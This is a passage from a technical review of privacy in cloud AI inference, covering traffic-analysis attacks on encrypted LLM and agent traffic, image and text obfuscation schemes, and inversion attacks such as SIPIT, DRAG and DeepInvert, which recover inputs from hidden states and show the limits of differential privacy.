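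Users can ask for unstreamed replies, which hides the sequence of token sizes but not the total length and time. Microsoft also suggests a VPN, which carries a user's traffic through an encrypted tunnel. This makes eavesdropping on the local network harder, but the VPN operator can see the same TLS packets that the internet provider could otherwise see.

### Traffic from AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a task and carries it out in steps, often using other software. Each step starts a new exchange with the model, so the traffic reflects the structure of the work as well as the length of the replies. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,838 recorded runs in which teams of agents worked on ten kinds of task, such as coding, contract analysis and clinical reasoning. A classifier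 identified the kind of task from the encrypted traffic about 85% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

The researchers then removed every feature based on the amount of data, which roughly imitates perfect padding. Accuracy fell to between 54% and 59%. Padding alone would therefore hide a good deal, but an eavesdropper could still do far better than chance from timing.

The researchers also tested 60,000 ordinary chats. Using only the replies, the attack sorted prompts into six categories with 67.4% accuracy, compared with 16.7% for guessing. The conditions favoured the attacker, because the researchers ran the models on their own server and the classifier only had to choose from categories it had trained on. The chats also used only 60 different prompts. When the researchers trained the classifier on agent teams organised in one way and tested it on teams organised in another, accuracy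 fell from 83% to 52%.

An eavesdropper can also try to identify the agent. The AgentPrint attack in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) identified agents with an F1 score of 0.866 out of 1 (F1 is another combination of precision and recall), according to *Detecting Shadow AI*. It then inferred personal attributes from the agents someone used over time. Regular use of a legal or medical agent, for instance, can reveal something about a person even if nobody can read the conversations. *ANT* (2026) is a dataset of agent traffic meant to help organisations see what agents are doing on their networks without reading what users write.

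### Why obfuscating the prompt doesn't remove the leak

None of these attacks requires access to the server, and most of them use the encrypted traffic of the reply. Obfuscating the input does not by itself change the reply's length or timing. If a program on the device replaces a patient's name with a placeholder, the model still writes much the same medical advice at much the same speed. A scheme that also disguised every token of the reply would change the token lengths, but an eavesdropper could still count the tokens and time the pauses between them.

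The size of the prompt also leaks information. Pouryousef and colleagues reached 51.7% accuracy on the six categories from the request traffic alone, largely because some kinds of prompt were much longer than others. An obfuscation method that roughly preserves the text's length would not remove this leak, so the device would also need to pad the prompt.

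## Experiments with obfuscated images and sensor data

Obfuscation is meant to hide data from the operator, which receives the contents of messages as well as their size and timing. Much of the early testing used small images, where anyone can easily see how much an attacker has recovered.

### An obfuscator trained against a restorer

Leroux and colleagues' scheme uses three neural networks. The obfuscator runs on the device and converts an image into an altered image of the same size. The classifier runs in the cloud and identifies the object in the altered image. It was pretrained on ordinary photographs, and its weights stay fixed. The deobfuscator simulates an attacker by trying to reconstruct the original image from the altered one.

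Training uses two error measures, called losses. The classification loss is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. The reconstruction loss is the pixel-by-pixel distance between the original picture and the deobfuscator's version. Training adjusts the obfuscator to minimise the classification loss and maximise the reconstruction loss. It adjusts the deobfuscator only to minimise the reconstruction loss. The two networks train at the same time, so each keeps adapting to the other.

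The test used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32×32-pixel colour images in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. The accuracy of the ResNet50 classifier fell from 95.1% on the original images to 90.2% on the obfuscated ones. The device did 2.1% as much arithmetic as the classifier, and the obfuscator took up 1.2 MB. Three other classifiers lost between 4.1 and 5.0 percentage points. Leroux and colleagues consider this loss reasonable for the added privacy, but it doubled ResNet50's error rate.

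Training the obfuscator requires the classifier's weights, because the procedure traces each error back through the classifier to learn how to alter the picture. Those weights may be unavailable, so the researchers also tested each obfuscator with classifiers it had not been trained with. Accuracy ranged from 13.0% to 74.0%, compared with 10% for guessing. Obfuscators transferred poorly even between two copies of the ResNet18 classifier that differed only in their random starting weights, with 53.8% accuracy in one direction and 72.6% in the other. An operator that updated its model would probably have to send every device a new obfuscator.

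The deobfuscator's images lacked fine detail but still showed the background colour and the object's position. The operator also computes the label, so it knows what kind of thing the image shows. If the classifier identified skin diseases, the operator would learn the diagnosis however well the device had obfuscated the photograph.

### Jointly trained and adaptive attackers

The restored pictures show only that one particular deobfuscator failed to retrieve the originals, though Leroux and colleagues present them as proof that nobody can. That deobfuscator was at a disadvantage because it was a small network and the obfuscator kept changing during training. If the deobfuscator has just learned to restore ordinary pictures and the obfuscator switches to sending photographic negatives, the reconstruction loss jumps, although a negative hides nothing. By the time the deobfuscator has learned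 to reverse negatives, the obfuscator may have changed again. A high reconstruction loss at the end of training can therefore mean that the information is gone, or just that the deobfuscator hasn't yet adapted to the latest change.

An obfuscator stops changing once it is on a user's phone. An adaptive attacker can then run any number of photographs through it and train a larger network on the resulting pairs of original and obfuscated pictures for as long as necessary. The published experiment doesn't include this attack.

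Yang, Li and colleagues, in *Measuring Data Reconstruction Defenses in Collaborative Inference Systems* (2022), tested close relatives of the method this way. They used split inference, so the defences protected hidden states instead of images. One defence was adversarial training, which trains a protector against a restorer as the method does, but also trains the classifier.

The team first trained an "inverse network" on pairs of images and hidden states, a method from *Model Inversion Attacks Against Collaborative Inference* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2019). It then added its own step, in which the attacker trains an unprotected copy of the classifier on similar images and sends the same images through both the copy and the real device software. Another network learns to convert the protected hidden states into the ones the unprotected copy would have produced. The inverse network takes these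 converted states as input.

The usual score for the rebuilt pictures is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares their brightness, contrast and structure with the originals. A perfect copy scores 1. The following results are for photographs of celebrities' faces, with adversarial training as the defence.

| Last step on the device | No defence | Defence, fresh inverse network | Defence, added cleaning step |
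|---|---|---|---|
| Second block of layers | 0.785 | 0.370 | 0.618 |
| Third block | 0.698 | 0.331 | 0.452 |
| Fourth block | 0.625 | 0.369 | 0.417 |
| Averaging step | 0.551 | 0.405 | 0.420 |
| First fully connected layer | 0.452 | 0.399 | 0.397 |

At the earliest split, the cleaning step recovered more than half of the score lost to the defence. The same attack raised the score from 0.289 to 0.500 against random noise, and from 0.416 to 0.591 against a defence that sets 90% of the hidden values to zero. At the deepest splits it gained almost nothing. The scores of about 0.4 there don't mean that the attacker recovered a recognisable person, because the rebuilt images became more generic with depth and a vague average face resembles most portraits.

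The defences also reduced accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with a split after the first block, the attacker could rebuild pictures almost perfectly (SSIM 0.95) under the mildest adversarial training. The strongest version lowered the SSIM to 0.49 but cut the classifier's accuracy from 83.1% to 76.5%.

The attacker in these tests could send its own pictures through the device's half of the network and had a supply of similar images. Both assumptions are plausible for an operator that wrote the app. The attacker didn't need to know the classifier's exact design, because copies with three different designs worked about equally well.

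### Obfuscation on small connected devices

*Lightweight and Unobtrusive Data Obfuscation at IoT Edge for Remote Inference* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) proposed ObfNet for devices such as voice assistants and smart glasses. The operator places a small, untrained network in front of its fixed classifier and trains that network on the classification loss alone, with no opposing network. The operator repeats this with different random starting weights and sends each device its own set of the resulting obfuscators, from which the device picks at random.

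Obfuscation reduced accuracy only slightly in all three tasks. The average loss was 0.10 to 1.15 percentage points for spoken digits, from a starting accuracy of 99.5%, and 0.12 to 2.81 points for photographs of American Sign Language gestures, from 99.82%. The loss for handwritten digits was in a similar range. Obfuscating one sample took 0.2 to 11 milliseconds on a small Google circuit board.

The evidence for privacy is much weaker. Ten students listened to 40 obfuscated recordings of spoken digits and named the right digit between 4% and 7% of the time, depending on the obfuscator, compared with 10% for guessing. The researchers looked at the obfuscated pictures themselves and could not make out any digits or gestures. But the operator's classifier recognised the obfuscated digits more than 98% of the time on average, so the recordings still held information that a machine could read.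 A test with human listeners therefore gives little evidence of privacy against an attacker who uses a neural network.

Xu and colleagues also argue that the operator can't recover the input from the obfuscator's output, because the obfuscator uses a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so many different inputs give the same output. This is true of a single output number, but an obfuscator sends hundreds or thousands, which can together identify the input exactly. For example, suppose it sends two numbers, the input with negatives set to zero and the input with its sign flipped and then negatives set to zero. An input of 11 gives (11, 0) and an input of −11 gives (0, 11).

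Narrow obfuscators destroy information. The smallest one for handwritten digits squeezes 784 pixel values through eight numbers, which can't preserve every stroke. But the operator is well placed to recover whatever survives. It trained every obfuscator and has the original training data, so it can produce unlimited pairs of original and obfuscated data for each one and only has to guess which obfuscator the device picked.

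In these tasks, the device could often have run the whole classifier itself. The same Google board ran the handwriting classifier in about 8 milliseconds and the sign-language classifier in about 100. Sending the data to the cloud was faster only on connections above 15 megabits per second. The operator's wish to keep its model secret was a better reason than speed for using the cloud.

### Secret mixtures and learned noise

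In *DataMix* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2020), the device blends its inputs using mixing coefficients that it keeps secret. The cloud computes on the blends, and the device separates the answers. For example, if a pixel has the value 100 in one picture and 40 in another, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give 82. The cloud operator sees the 82 but not the weights. The device does less than 20% of the arithmetic, and the researchers report negligible accuracy loss on image and speech data, with no leakage of private information.

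The claim of no leakage holds only if the blends cannot be separated without the coefficients. Only a few secret coefficients protect thousands of pixels. If a device sent two different blends of the same two photographs, an attacker could try coefficients until both separated pictures looked like natural photographs. Whether this works against a particular scheme depends on how many inputs it blends and how often it changes the coefficients.

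Another group of defences adds noise to hidden states. Plain random noise damages accuracy, so *Shredder* (2019) learns noise distributions that disturb the classifier as little as possible. In tests on six networks for images and text, this noise reduced the mutual information between the input and the transmitted data by 74.70%, with an average accuracy loss of 1.58%. Mutual information measures how much, on average, one quantity reveals about another. A later method, Cloak, applies learned noise to the input to suppress features that the classifier doesn't need.

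A user can't tell from a 74.70% reduction in information what an attacker can recover, because the measure counts all information equally, whether it concerns the texture of a wall or a person's identity. A photograph can lose most of its information and still show whose face it is, as a heavily compressed picture often does.

Reconstruction attacks test this more directly. In *From Split to Share*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2025) attacked Shredder on CIFAR-10 with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing random noise step by step. The reconstructed images had an SSIM of 0.782, compared with 0.952 without a defence, while classification accuracy fell from 96.8% to 92.4%. On faces, Shredder lowered the SSIM from 0.840 to 0.615. The researchers were promoting a rival method, so they had no reason to look for Shredder's best settings, but the result agrees with what Yang and colleagues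 found for other kinds of noise.

### Rebuilding images from hidden states

He and colleagues gave an early answer to how many layers the device has to run in split inference before an attacker can no longer rebuild the input. They used a CIFAR-10 classifier with six convolutional layers, which combine neighbouring pixels, followed by two fully connected layers, which combine all the values from the previous layer.

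In the first attack, the operator knows the weights of the device's layers. It runs a plain grey image through those layers and compares the result with the hidden state that the user sent. It then repeatedly adjusts the image to bring the two closer, while also favouring smooth images over speckled ones. The SSIM between the reconstructed and original images was 0.996 when the device ran one convolutional layer, 0.694 after four and 0.163 after all six. The researchers treated anything below 0.3 as unrecognisable.

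The operator doesn't need the weights if it can query the device's layers. An inverse network trained on the classifier's own training images scored 0.999, 0.694 and 0.312 at the same three splits. Training it on different images of the same kind made little difference at the first two splits. When the attacker could only query with random noise, the score at the middle split fell from 0.694 to 0.293. An attacker who could neither query the device's layers nor see their weights had to build a substitute for them, and did well only at the first split.

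He et al. recommended running at least one fully connected layer on the device, because it combines information from the whole image and usually produces a smaller output. But these layers usually come at the end of such networks, so a phone that runs one has already done most of the work it was meant to offload.

Later attacks made depth less protective. According to *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (2025), an early improvement on the 2019 method still matched hidden states but used a neural network as a better guide to what natural images look like. Diffusion models are a better guide still, since they have learned from huge image collections. *DIA* (Chen et al., 2024) reports that its diffusion attack raised SSIM over earlier attacks by an average of 29% on ordinary convolutional networks and 55% on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches.

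*DRAG* (Lei, Chen and Chen, 2025) describes an attack that uses the public image generator Stable Diffusion. At each step of generation, the attack adjusts the picture so that its hidden state moves closer to the user's. Lei, Chen and Chen compared it with the 2019 attack on CLIP-ViT-B/16, a widely used vision transformer with 12 layers. The scores below use a version of SSIM that compares the pictures at several scales.

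| Layers run on the device | 2019 attack | DRAG |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (patches just encoded) | 0.889 | 0.959 |
| 3 | 0.861 | 0.950 |
| 6 | 0.689 | 0.903 |
| 9 | 0.496 | 0.797 |
| 12 | 0.388 | 0.674 |

DRAG rebuilt pictures about as well with all 12 layers on the device as the older attack did with six. The experiment used only 30 images. The attacker knew the weights of the layers on the device, which is realistic because many applications use a public vision model without changing it.

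The same paper tests an adaptive attack against DISCO, a defence that removes some channels of the hidden state. The zeros left in those channels disrupted DRAG, and the score after layer 12 fell to 0.079. When the researchers changed the attack to ignore channels with unusually small values, the score rose to 0.456, so the first test had overstated how well DISCO worked.

Lei and colleagues also tried shuffling the image patches before sending them, which takes the device almost no computation and does not matter for tasks such as classification. A small network could still predict a patch's exact original position 21.4% of the time, and its predictions were off by only 2.34 positions on average. The reconstructed images were worse, but some kept key features of the originals.

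DRAG refines each picture over many steps and needs the weights. *What Your Features Reveal* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) presents FIA-Flow, an attack that works without the weights. It learns from pairs of images and hidden states, then rebuilds each new picture in a single step. The researchers trained it on 4,096 pairs and tested it on the four main stages of ResNet50. A separate classifier recognised the right object in 71.3% of the pictures rebuilt from the first stage, 71.0% from the second, 69.8% from the third and 36.8% from the fourth. With only 128 training pairs, the fourth-stage figure was 27.7%. Even perfect copies would score below 100%, because the classifier mislabels some of the original photographs.

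Two defences that had looked promising, including DISCO, lowered the first-stage figure only to 59.0% and 62.2%. The attacker didn't need to know how either defence worked, because the training pairs contained its effects.

However, a rebuilt picture can show the right object without matching the original photograph. The last stage of a classifier holds a lot of information about the object's class, so a good image generator can draw a convincing dog without reproducing the user's dog. Consistent with this explanation, when the researchers let the generator take five steps instead of one at the fourth stage, a language model judged that the original and rebuilt pictures showed the same object in 37.3% of cases instead of 18.0%, although pixel accuracy fell slightly. For deep splits, these attacks show that the content of a picture leaks, but they are weaker evidence about its details, since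 the generator may have invented them.

### Dividing the hidden state among servers

Liu, Wen and colleagues accept that a single hidden state is too easy to invert, so they avoid sending one to any single operator. In PrivDFS, the device runs one convolutional layer and divides the result into several shares, normally three. It blurs and mixes the values, adds noise, and rearranges patches of the image so that each share contains scattered fragments. Each share goes to a different server, which runs its own classifier on it. The device combines the partial answers, so no server sees the final label.

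The first test assumed an attacker who controlled one of the three servers and had pictures similar to the user's but from a different collection. A diffusion attack on CIFAR-10 reached an SSIM of 0.432, compared with 0.952 for ordinary split inference with the same amount of computation on the device. On faces, the SSIM was 0.129, compared with 0.840. An attacker who controlled three of six servers did hardly better. Ordinary split inference gave similar protection on CIFAR-10 only when the device did 206.7 million arithmetic operations per picture instead of 2.9 million.

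PrivDFS lowered the classifier's accuracy from 96.8% to 92.5%, which more than doubled its errors, so the paper's claim of no loss of accuracy holds only in comparison with other defences. When the researchers removed the step that rearranges patches, accuracy rose to 96.4% and the attacker's SSIM rose to 0.909. Nearly all the protection and nearly all the loss of accuracy therefore come from this step.

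A stronger attacker, trained on images from the same collection as the user's pictures, raised the score on CIFAR-10 to 0.472. Liu and colleagues then used adversarial training against a diffusion model, which lowered the score to 0.268 with almost no further loss of accuracy. The diffusion model is a much more capable attacker than the small deobfuscator of 2018. But the attacks in training and testing were both diffusion models trained to rebuild pictures from shares, so the result may not carry over to other kinds of attack.

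The third attacker had the entire training set. To counter this, the researchers gave each user one of several secret keys, which determine how the device mixes and rearranges the values. An attack trained for the right key still worked, with an SSIM of 0.77, but it produced noise when applied to data protected by a different key, with an SSIM of 0.19. A key therefore helps only if the attacker can't collect training pairs under it, for instance by querying the user's own software. With 16 keys, an attacker could still train an attack for each key and try them all, and the users' accuracy had already fallen to 85.0%.

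Liu and colleagues also tested whether one server could work out the label by itself. The classifier on each share did no better than guessing, with accuracies of 10.8%, 8.5% and 10.4%. But these classifiers were trained jointly, whereas an adaptive attacker would train a new one on a single share. The paper doesn't report that test.

PrivDFS depends on separate operators never pooling their shares, which is hard for a user to check. It also needs several servers to do the work of one, and new training for each network design. So far it handles only classification. The researchers say text generation would be harder because each new word depends heavily on the words before it.

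## Experiments with obfuscated text sent to language models

Text gives an attacker an advantage that pictures don't, because a prompt is a sequence of tokens from a fixed list. The developers of open models publish that list together with each token's embedding. Llama 3, an open model from Meta, has about 128,000 tokens, so someone trying to rebuild a prompt sent to it only has to choose each token from those 128,000.

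Suppose an embedding table lists "cold" as (1, 3), "flu" as (2, 1) and "rent" as (5, 0). The device adds noise to the vector for "cold" and sends (1.4, 2.5). The operator measures the distance from this point to each row and finds that "cold" is closest. This recovers the word exactly, whereas a photograph rebuilt from noisy data usually stays a little blurred.

The fixed list of tokens also makes one kind of attack harder. The image attacks adjusted a grey picture step by step towards the original, and every intermediate result was still a picture, but no token lies halfway between "cold" and "flu". Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*, give this as the reason image methods don't carry over to text.

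### Recovering prompts from plain hidden states

In split inference, each hidden state that the operator receives mixes information from several tokens, so the operator can't simply look it up in the embedding table. This mixing might seem to lose information and give many prompts the same hidden state.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different prompts almost never produce the same hidden state. Their proof treats the distance between two prompts' hidden states as a function of the model's weights. The operations in a standard language model are smooth enough (real-analytic) that this distance is either zero for all possible weights or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. They rule out the first case by constructing weights for which the distance isn't zero. Training starts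 from random weights, which have zero probability of falling in that set, and any finite number of ordinary training steps keeps that probability at zero.

The theorem applies to exact real numbers, but computers round. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) repeats this caveat when it extends the result to the model's probabilities for the next token. Rounding doesn't seem to matter much in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of hidden states from 100,000 prompts and found none closer than one millionth, their threshold for a match. For Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.620 after the last.

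Even when only one prompt matches the hidden states, finding it can be hard, and *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) attributes the whole difficulty of recovering the text to this search. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SIPIT, relies on the fact that these models read from left to right, so the hidden state at the third position depends only on the first three tokens. The attacker tries candidates for the first token until the hidden state matches, keeps that token, and moves on to the second. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, recovering a 100-token prompt takes at most 100 × 128,000 = 12.8 million trials, although there are 128,000¹⁰⁰ possible prompts.

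SIPIT exactly recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 Small, an old, small model, in 28 seconds on average. It also recovered 10-token prompts without error from compressed versions of two larger models, trying only about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token. The attacker needs the model's weights and the hidden state at every position, which an operator in split inference normally has.

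The guarantee holds only while any error in the hidden state is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates, so a device can remove the guarantee by adding more noise than that. It also fails if two tokens share an embedding. Nikolaou and colleagues regard shared embeddings as an artificial exception, but some defences create them on purpose.

Dong, Meng et al. (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, tested whether running more layers on the device protects the prompt. Their attacks start with blank embeddings, adjust them until the device's layers turn them into the hidden states that the user sent, and then pick the nearest real token at each position. For deep layers, where adjusting the embeddings freely became unstable, the attack instead builds each embedding from about 4,000 fixed components.

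The table covers 479 prompts of up to 63 tokens on a 32-layer version of Llama 2. Token F1 measures the overlap between the recovered and original tokens, out of 100.

| Layers run on the device | Token F1 | Prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.2 | 52.6% |
| 8 | 82.6 | 48.2% |
| 16 | 69.1 | 31.7% |
| 24 | 75.3 | 27.4% |
| 32 (all) | 56.0 | 4.0% |

An older attack, which tried to choose tokens directly, recovered nothing after only two layers, so anyone relying on it would have concluded that hidden states were safe. The operator also sees the replies, and an earlier method that uses only replies rebuilt 16.2% of the same prompts exactly. Running every layer on the device therefore wouldn't help much if the operator still received the output.

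The attack also worked on longer prompts. From the middle layer of Llama 3 8B, it recovered a medical prompt of 4,112 tokens with an F1 of 86.9. It recovered none of the long Llama 3 prompts exactly, but many of the errors were close, such as "boyfriend" for "friend". With Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming model from Alibaba, the attack recovered half or more of the long coding prompts exactly at its best settings.

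These attacks depend on knowing the device's weights. When Dong and colleagues attacked fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 and knew only the original model, their best F1 was 43.4, even after they trained the original to imitate the fine-tuned one. Another of their attacks doesn't need the weights, because it trains a translation model on pairs of prompts and hidden states. It recovered 61.4% of short prompts exactly, but after training on general prompts it couldn't produce meaningful text for programming questions. Keeping the weights secret might therefore hinder an outside auditor who sees hidden states, but not an operator that supplied the device's layers.

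Qu and colleagues studied a different arrangement, in which volunteers each run some of a large model's layers. When a 65-billion-parameter Llama model is split across four computers, the last one receives hidden states that have already passed through three-quarters of the layers. The researchers' attack recovered 88.4% of the tokens from these hidden states, compared with 22.8% for the best earlier method. It still recovered 79.5% when they added random noise to the hidden states.

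Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Schatbakhsh (2026), in *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks*, train the system to send hidden states that carry as little information about the prompt as possible. They report up to 35% less attack success than with existing defences. Even this best case leaves an attacker with much of the prompt if the attack was recovering most of the tokens. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* reports that fresh random masks, which only protected hardware can remove, cut token recovery from over 97.5% to 1.34%.

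### Four ways to disguise text

Most obfuscation schemes for text combine a few basic techniques. The simplest is to renumber the vocabulary. The device shuffles the token numbers with a secret rule π and rearranges the embedding table to match, so that row i of the new table holds the embedding of token π(i):

E′[i] = E[π(i)]

The operator can run the model on the new numbers without knowing which words they stand for. However, the embedding rows haven't changed, so anyone can match them against the public table. Renumbering also works like a simple substitution cipher, in which the most common number probably stands for a comma or "the". Designers therefore usually add another protection, such as the geometric transformation that SentinelLMs applies to the embeddings.

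A second technique merges similar tokens. The device groups tokens into clusters and sends the cluster's average instead of the token's own numbers:

h′ = average of h over all tokens in the cluster

If "cold" (1, 3) and "flu" (2, 1) share a cluster, both are replaced by their average, (1.5, 2). Neither an observer nor the model can then tell the two words apart from these numbers alone, though the rest of the sentence may reveal which word was used. ObfusLM, a 2025 scheme, combines this merging with secret renumbering.

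The device can also replace each token at random with another, preferably a similar one. Finally, it can leave the tokens alone and add noise to the hidden states:

h′ = normalise(h) + e

Normalising hidden states limits how far apart any two of them can be, and a designer needs this limit to calculate how much random noise would hide the difference. A scheme called TextObfuscator does not normalise them, so it has no formal privacy guarantee however much noise it adds.

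### Differential privacy for words

Replacement and noise schemes usually rely on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a randomised output can reveal about its input. Take any two inputs x and x′ that the scheme promises to make hard to distinguish, and any output y. The limit is:

P(y given x) ≤ e^ε × P(y given x′)

The designer chooses the number ε (epsilon), and a smaller value gives more privacy. With an epsilon of 2, no output can be more than about 7.4 times as likely for one input as for the other. With an epsilon of 10, the ratio can reach about 22,000.

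*A Customized Text Sanitization Mechanism with Differential Privacy* (Chen, Mo and colleagues, 2022) introduces CusText, a replacement scheme that meets this limit. The device picks each candidate word with a probability proportional to exp(ε × u / 2), where u is the candidate's similarity to the original word on a scale from 0 to 1. The general formula also divides the exponent by the sensitivity, which is the most that u can change when the original word changes, but here the sensitivity is 1.

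Suppose the user writes "flu" and the candidates are "flu" itself, with similarity 1, "cold", with 0.5, and "fracture", with 0. With epsilon 2, the three weights are e¹ = 2.72, e^0.5 = 1.65 and e⁰ = 1, which add up to 5.37. The chance of keeping "flu" is 2.72 / 5.37, or 51%.

| Word sent | Similarity | Probability, epsilon 2 | Probability, epsilon 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| flu | 1 | 50.6% | 91.8% |
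| cold | 0.5 | 30.7% | 7.5% |
| fracture | 0 | 18.6% | 0.6% |

If the similarities are the same in the other direction, a user who writes "fracture" sends "flu" 18.6% of the time at epsilon 2. An operator who receives "flu" should then conclude that the original word was 2.7 times as likely to be "flu" as "fracture", before considering the rest of the sentence. At epsilon 10, the factor is 148. The scheme protects the user well at epsilon 2, but it changes about half the words.

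The number of candidate replacements for each word matters as much as epsilon. *Differential Privacy for Text Analytics via Natural Text Sanitization* (2021) introduced an earlier scheme, SanText, which can replace a word with any other word in the vocabulary. Each unsuitable replacement is unlikely, but there are tens of thousands of them, so SanText often picks one. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a model judging whether film reviews were positive was right about 50% of the time on SanText's output, no better than guessing. CusText allows only 20 similar candidates per word, and accuracy reached 70% to 72% at epsilon 1 to 3, compared with 90.5% on the original reviews.

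The smaller group weakens privacy because the guarantee covers only words in the same group. An operator who knows the groups can narrow the original word down to 20 candidates with certainty. If all 20 are diseases, the operator knows that the user named a disease, whatever the value of epsilon.

Repetition weakens the protection further, because the original word is always the most likely output. Chen and colleagues calculated how many times an attacker would have to see the same word replaced to identify it with 95% confidence. For "she", in one version of the scheme, it would take 1,000 times at epsilon 1, 80 at epsilon 3 and five at epsilon 8. Chat programs often resend the whole conversation with each new message, so a device would have to reuse its earlier replacements to avoid giving the operator a new sample each time.

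Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, reviewed 31 papers on protecting prompts and 11 publicly available tools. Differential privacy was common in the papers, but none of the tools used it. More than half of the papers didn't discuss limitations or cases where their method might fail.

### How DeepInvert attacks the disguises

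In *DeepInvert*, Huang, Hong and Wei (2026) attacked nine obfuscation schemes with one general method. They used four models and five tasks: judging film reviews, sorting news stories by topic, finding names in text, answering medical exam questions and answering questions about company emails. They did not test the covariant obfuscation scheme, which also alters the model, because its code wasn't public.

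In these tests, the device runs the first three layers and obfuscates the result. The attacker is the operator, which knows the model's design and how the scheme works. It also has some ordinary text of its own, but it doesn't know the user's secrets, such as how the vocabulary was shuffled.

The operator first imitates the device by obfuscating its own text with made-up secrets. It then trains a network to predict the original tokens from the obfuscated data. The best earlier attack, InvBert, does only this. Its weakness is that the user's shuffle and clusters differ from the made-up ones. As training continued, InvBert got better at undoing the operator's obfuscation and worse at undoing the user's.

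DeepInvert also learns from the users' real messages, which the operator has. The operator doesn't know which words they contain, but they show how the real scheme arranges words. For each message, the attack hides about 20% of the positions in one copy and 40% in another. It trains the network to give the same answers for the second copy as a slowly updated version of the network gives for the first. This pushes the network to work out words from their neighbours and to ignore quirks of the made-up secrets. The training targets are the slower version's 500 best guesses with their probabilities, because early in training the right token is usually somewhere on the list but seldom at the top.

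Huang and colleagues attribute the attack's success to structure that an obfuscation scheme has to preserve. ObfusLM moves "audience" far from its public embedding, which defeats simple matching. But it keeps most of the distances between words so that the model can still process the sentence, and the attack learns from these distances.

The table gives results for film reviews with RoBERTa, a medium-sized language model. Without defence, the model judged 95.4% of the reviews correctly. The token recovery rate is the share of tokens that the attacker's first guess gets right.

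| Scheme | Main techniques | Reviews judged correctly | Token recovery, best earlier attack | Token recovery, DeepInvert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentinelLMs | Renumbering | 94.7% | 100% | 100% |
| DataMix | Mixing | 90.0% | 81.9% | 93.8% |
| SanText, epsilon 3 | Replacement | 84.6% | 76.2% | 84.4% |
| CusText, epsilon 3 | Replacement | 93.0% | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| TextObfuscator, epsilon 3 | Merging, noise | 90.7% | 79.3% | 91.6% |
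| ObfusLM, epsilon 3 | Renumbering, merging | 89.8% | 72.4% | 82.7% |
| ObfusLM, epsilon 0.1 | Renumbering, merging | 86.4% | 26.2% | 73.5% |

An obfuscation scheme that resists several attacks may still be vulnerable to another. ObfusLM looked fairly safe at epsilon 0.1, the setting its designers recommend, because four earlier attacks recovered less than 18% of the tokens and InvBert recovered 26.2%. DeepInvert then recovered 73.5%. One successful attack is enough to refute a claim of protection at the tested setting, even if other attacks failed.

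The CusText row is weak evidence about the scheme Chen and colleagues published. With 20 candidates and epsilon 3, their rule keeps a word at most 19% of the time. But in Huang and colleagues' test, simple matching against the public table recovered 81.1% of the tokens, and such matching can't undo a replacement. The version tested there must have left most tokens unchanged, which would also explain why the model did so well on the reviews.

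Huang, Hong and Wei also co-wrote BumbleBee, a rival system based on encrypted computation, so they had little incentive to look for the obfuscation schemes' best settings, but they did use the settings that the schemes' designers recommend. Against ObfusLM, DeepInvert also used more computing power than InvBert, because it imitated the device with seven sets of made-up secrets instead of one. With a single set, it still recovered more than 60% of the tokens.

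The 73.5% figure applies to an operator that stores the obfuscated prompts and trains the attack on those same prompts, without knowing their contents. Any operator that keeps its logs can do this. For prompts the attack hadn't trained on, recovery was 54.5% with 1,821 other obfuscated messages to learn from, 40.2% with 50 and 34.4% with none. The attack recovered less when the operator's own text came from Wikipedia instead of film reviews, but it still recovered 47.1% of the tokens protected by ObfusLM and 73.3% of those protected by SanText.

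### Larger models and the exception for simple tasks

The attack also worked on models that write answers. With ObfusLM at epsilon 1, DeepInvert recovered 80.4% of the tokens in medical exam questions sent to Llama 3 8B and 85.2% of those sent to the larger Qwen3.5-27B. It recovered nearly as large a share of the sensitive tokens, such as diagnoses and drug names. ObfusLM also damaged the answers, lowering Llama 3's score for word overlap with the reference answer from 0.804 to 0.471 on a scale from 0 to 1.

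From one recovered question, an operator would correctly learn that a 32-year-old woman had come to the emergency department with vomiting and was taking fluoxetine, an antidepressant. But "major depressive disorder" became "minor", and a pulse of 132 became 110. The recovered text was fluent, so a reader wouldn't easily notice which details were wrong.

How well noise protected prompts depended on the model. Against a noise scheme called DPNR at epsilon 15, DeepInvert recovered 95.3% of the medical tokens with Llama 3 but only 33.1% with Qwen. The noise was the same size for both models, but it mattered less for Llama 3, whose hidden states were about four times as large. Because DPNR limits each number in the hidden state separately, a user can't tell from epsilon how well DPNR will protect a given model. It protected the prompt better with Qwen, but the answers became useless, and the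 score fell from 0.96 to 0.043.

Two other noise schemes, CAPE and DP-Forward, limit the hidden state as a whole and resisted the attack better. With both, the model scored an F1 of zero at finding names in text, but on the film reviews some settings kept it accurate and still limited how many tokens DeepInvert recovered. Judging a review takes only one yes-or-no decision, and many of its words suggest the same answer, so the model can tolerate heavy noise on each word. Huang and colleagues report this exception but still conclude that schemes resist their attack only by destroying usefulness, which the film review results contradict.

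A failed attack can be stronger evidence of privacy for differentially private schemes, because differential privacy limits every attacker, including future ones. The strength of that limit depends on epsilon. At epsilon 15, which Huang and colleagues used for DP-Forward on written answers, an output can be about 3.3 million times as likely for one input as for another, so the formal limit rules out almost nothing. DeepInvert recovered only 8.4% of the medical tokens from Llama 3 at that setting, but a better attack might recover more.

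## Mathematical analysis of secret transformations

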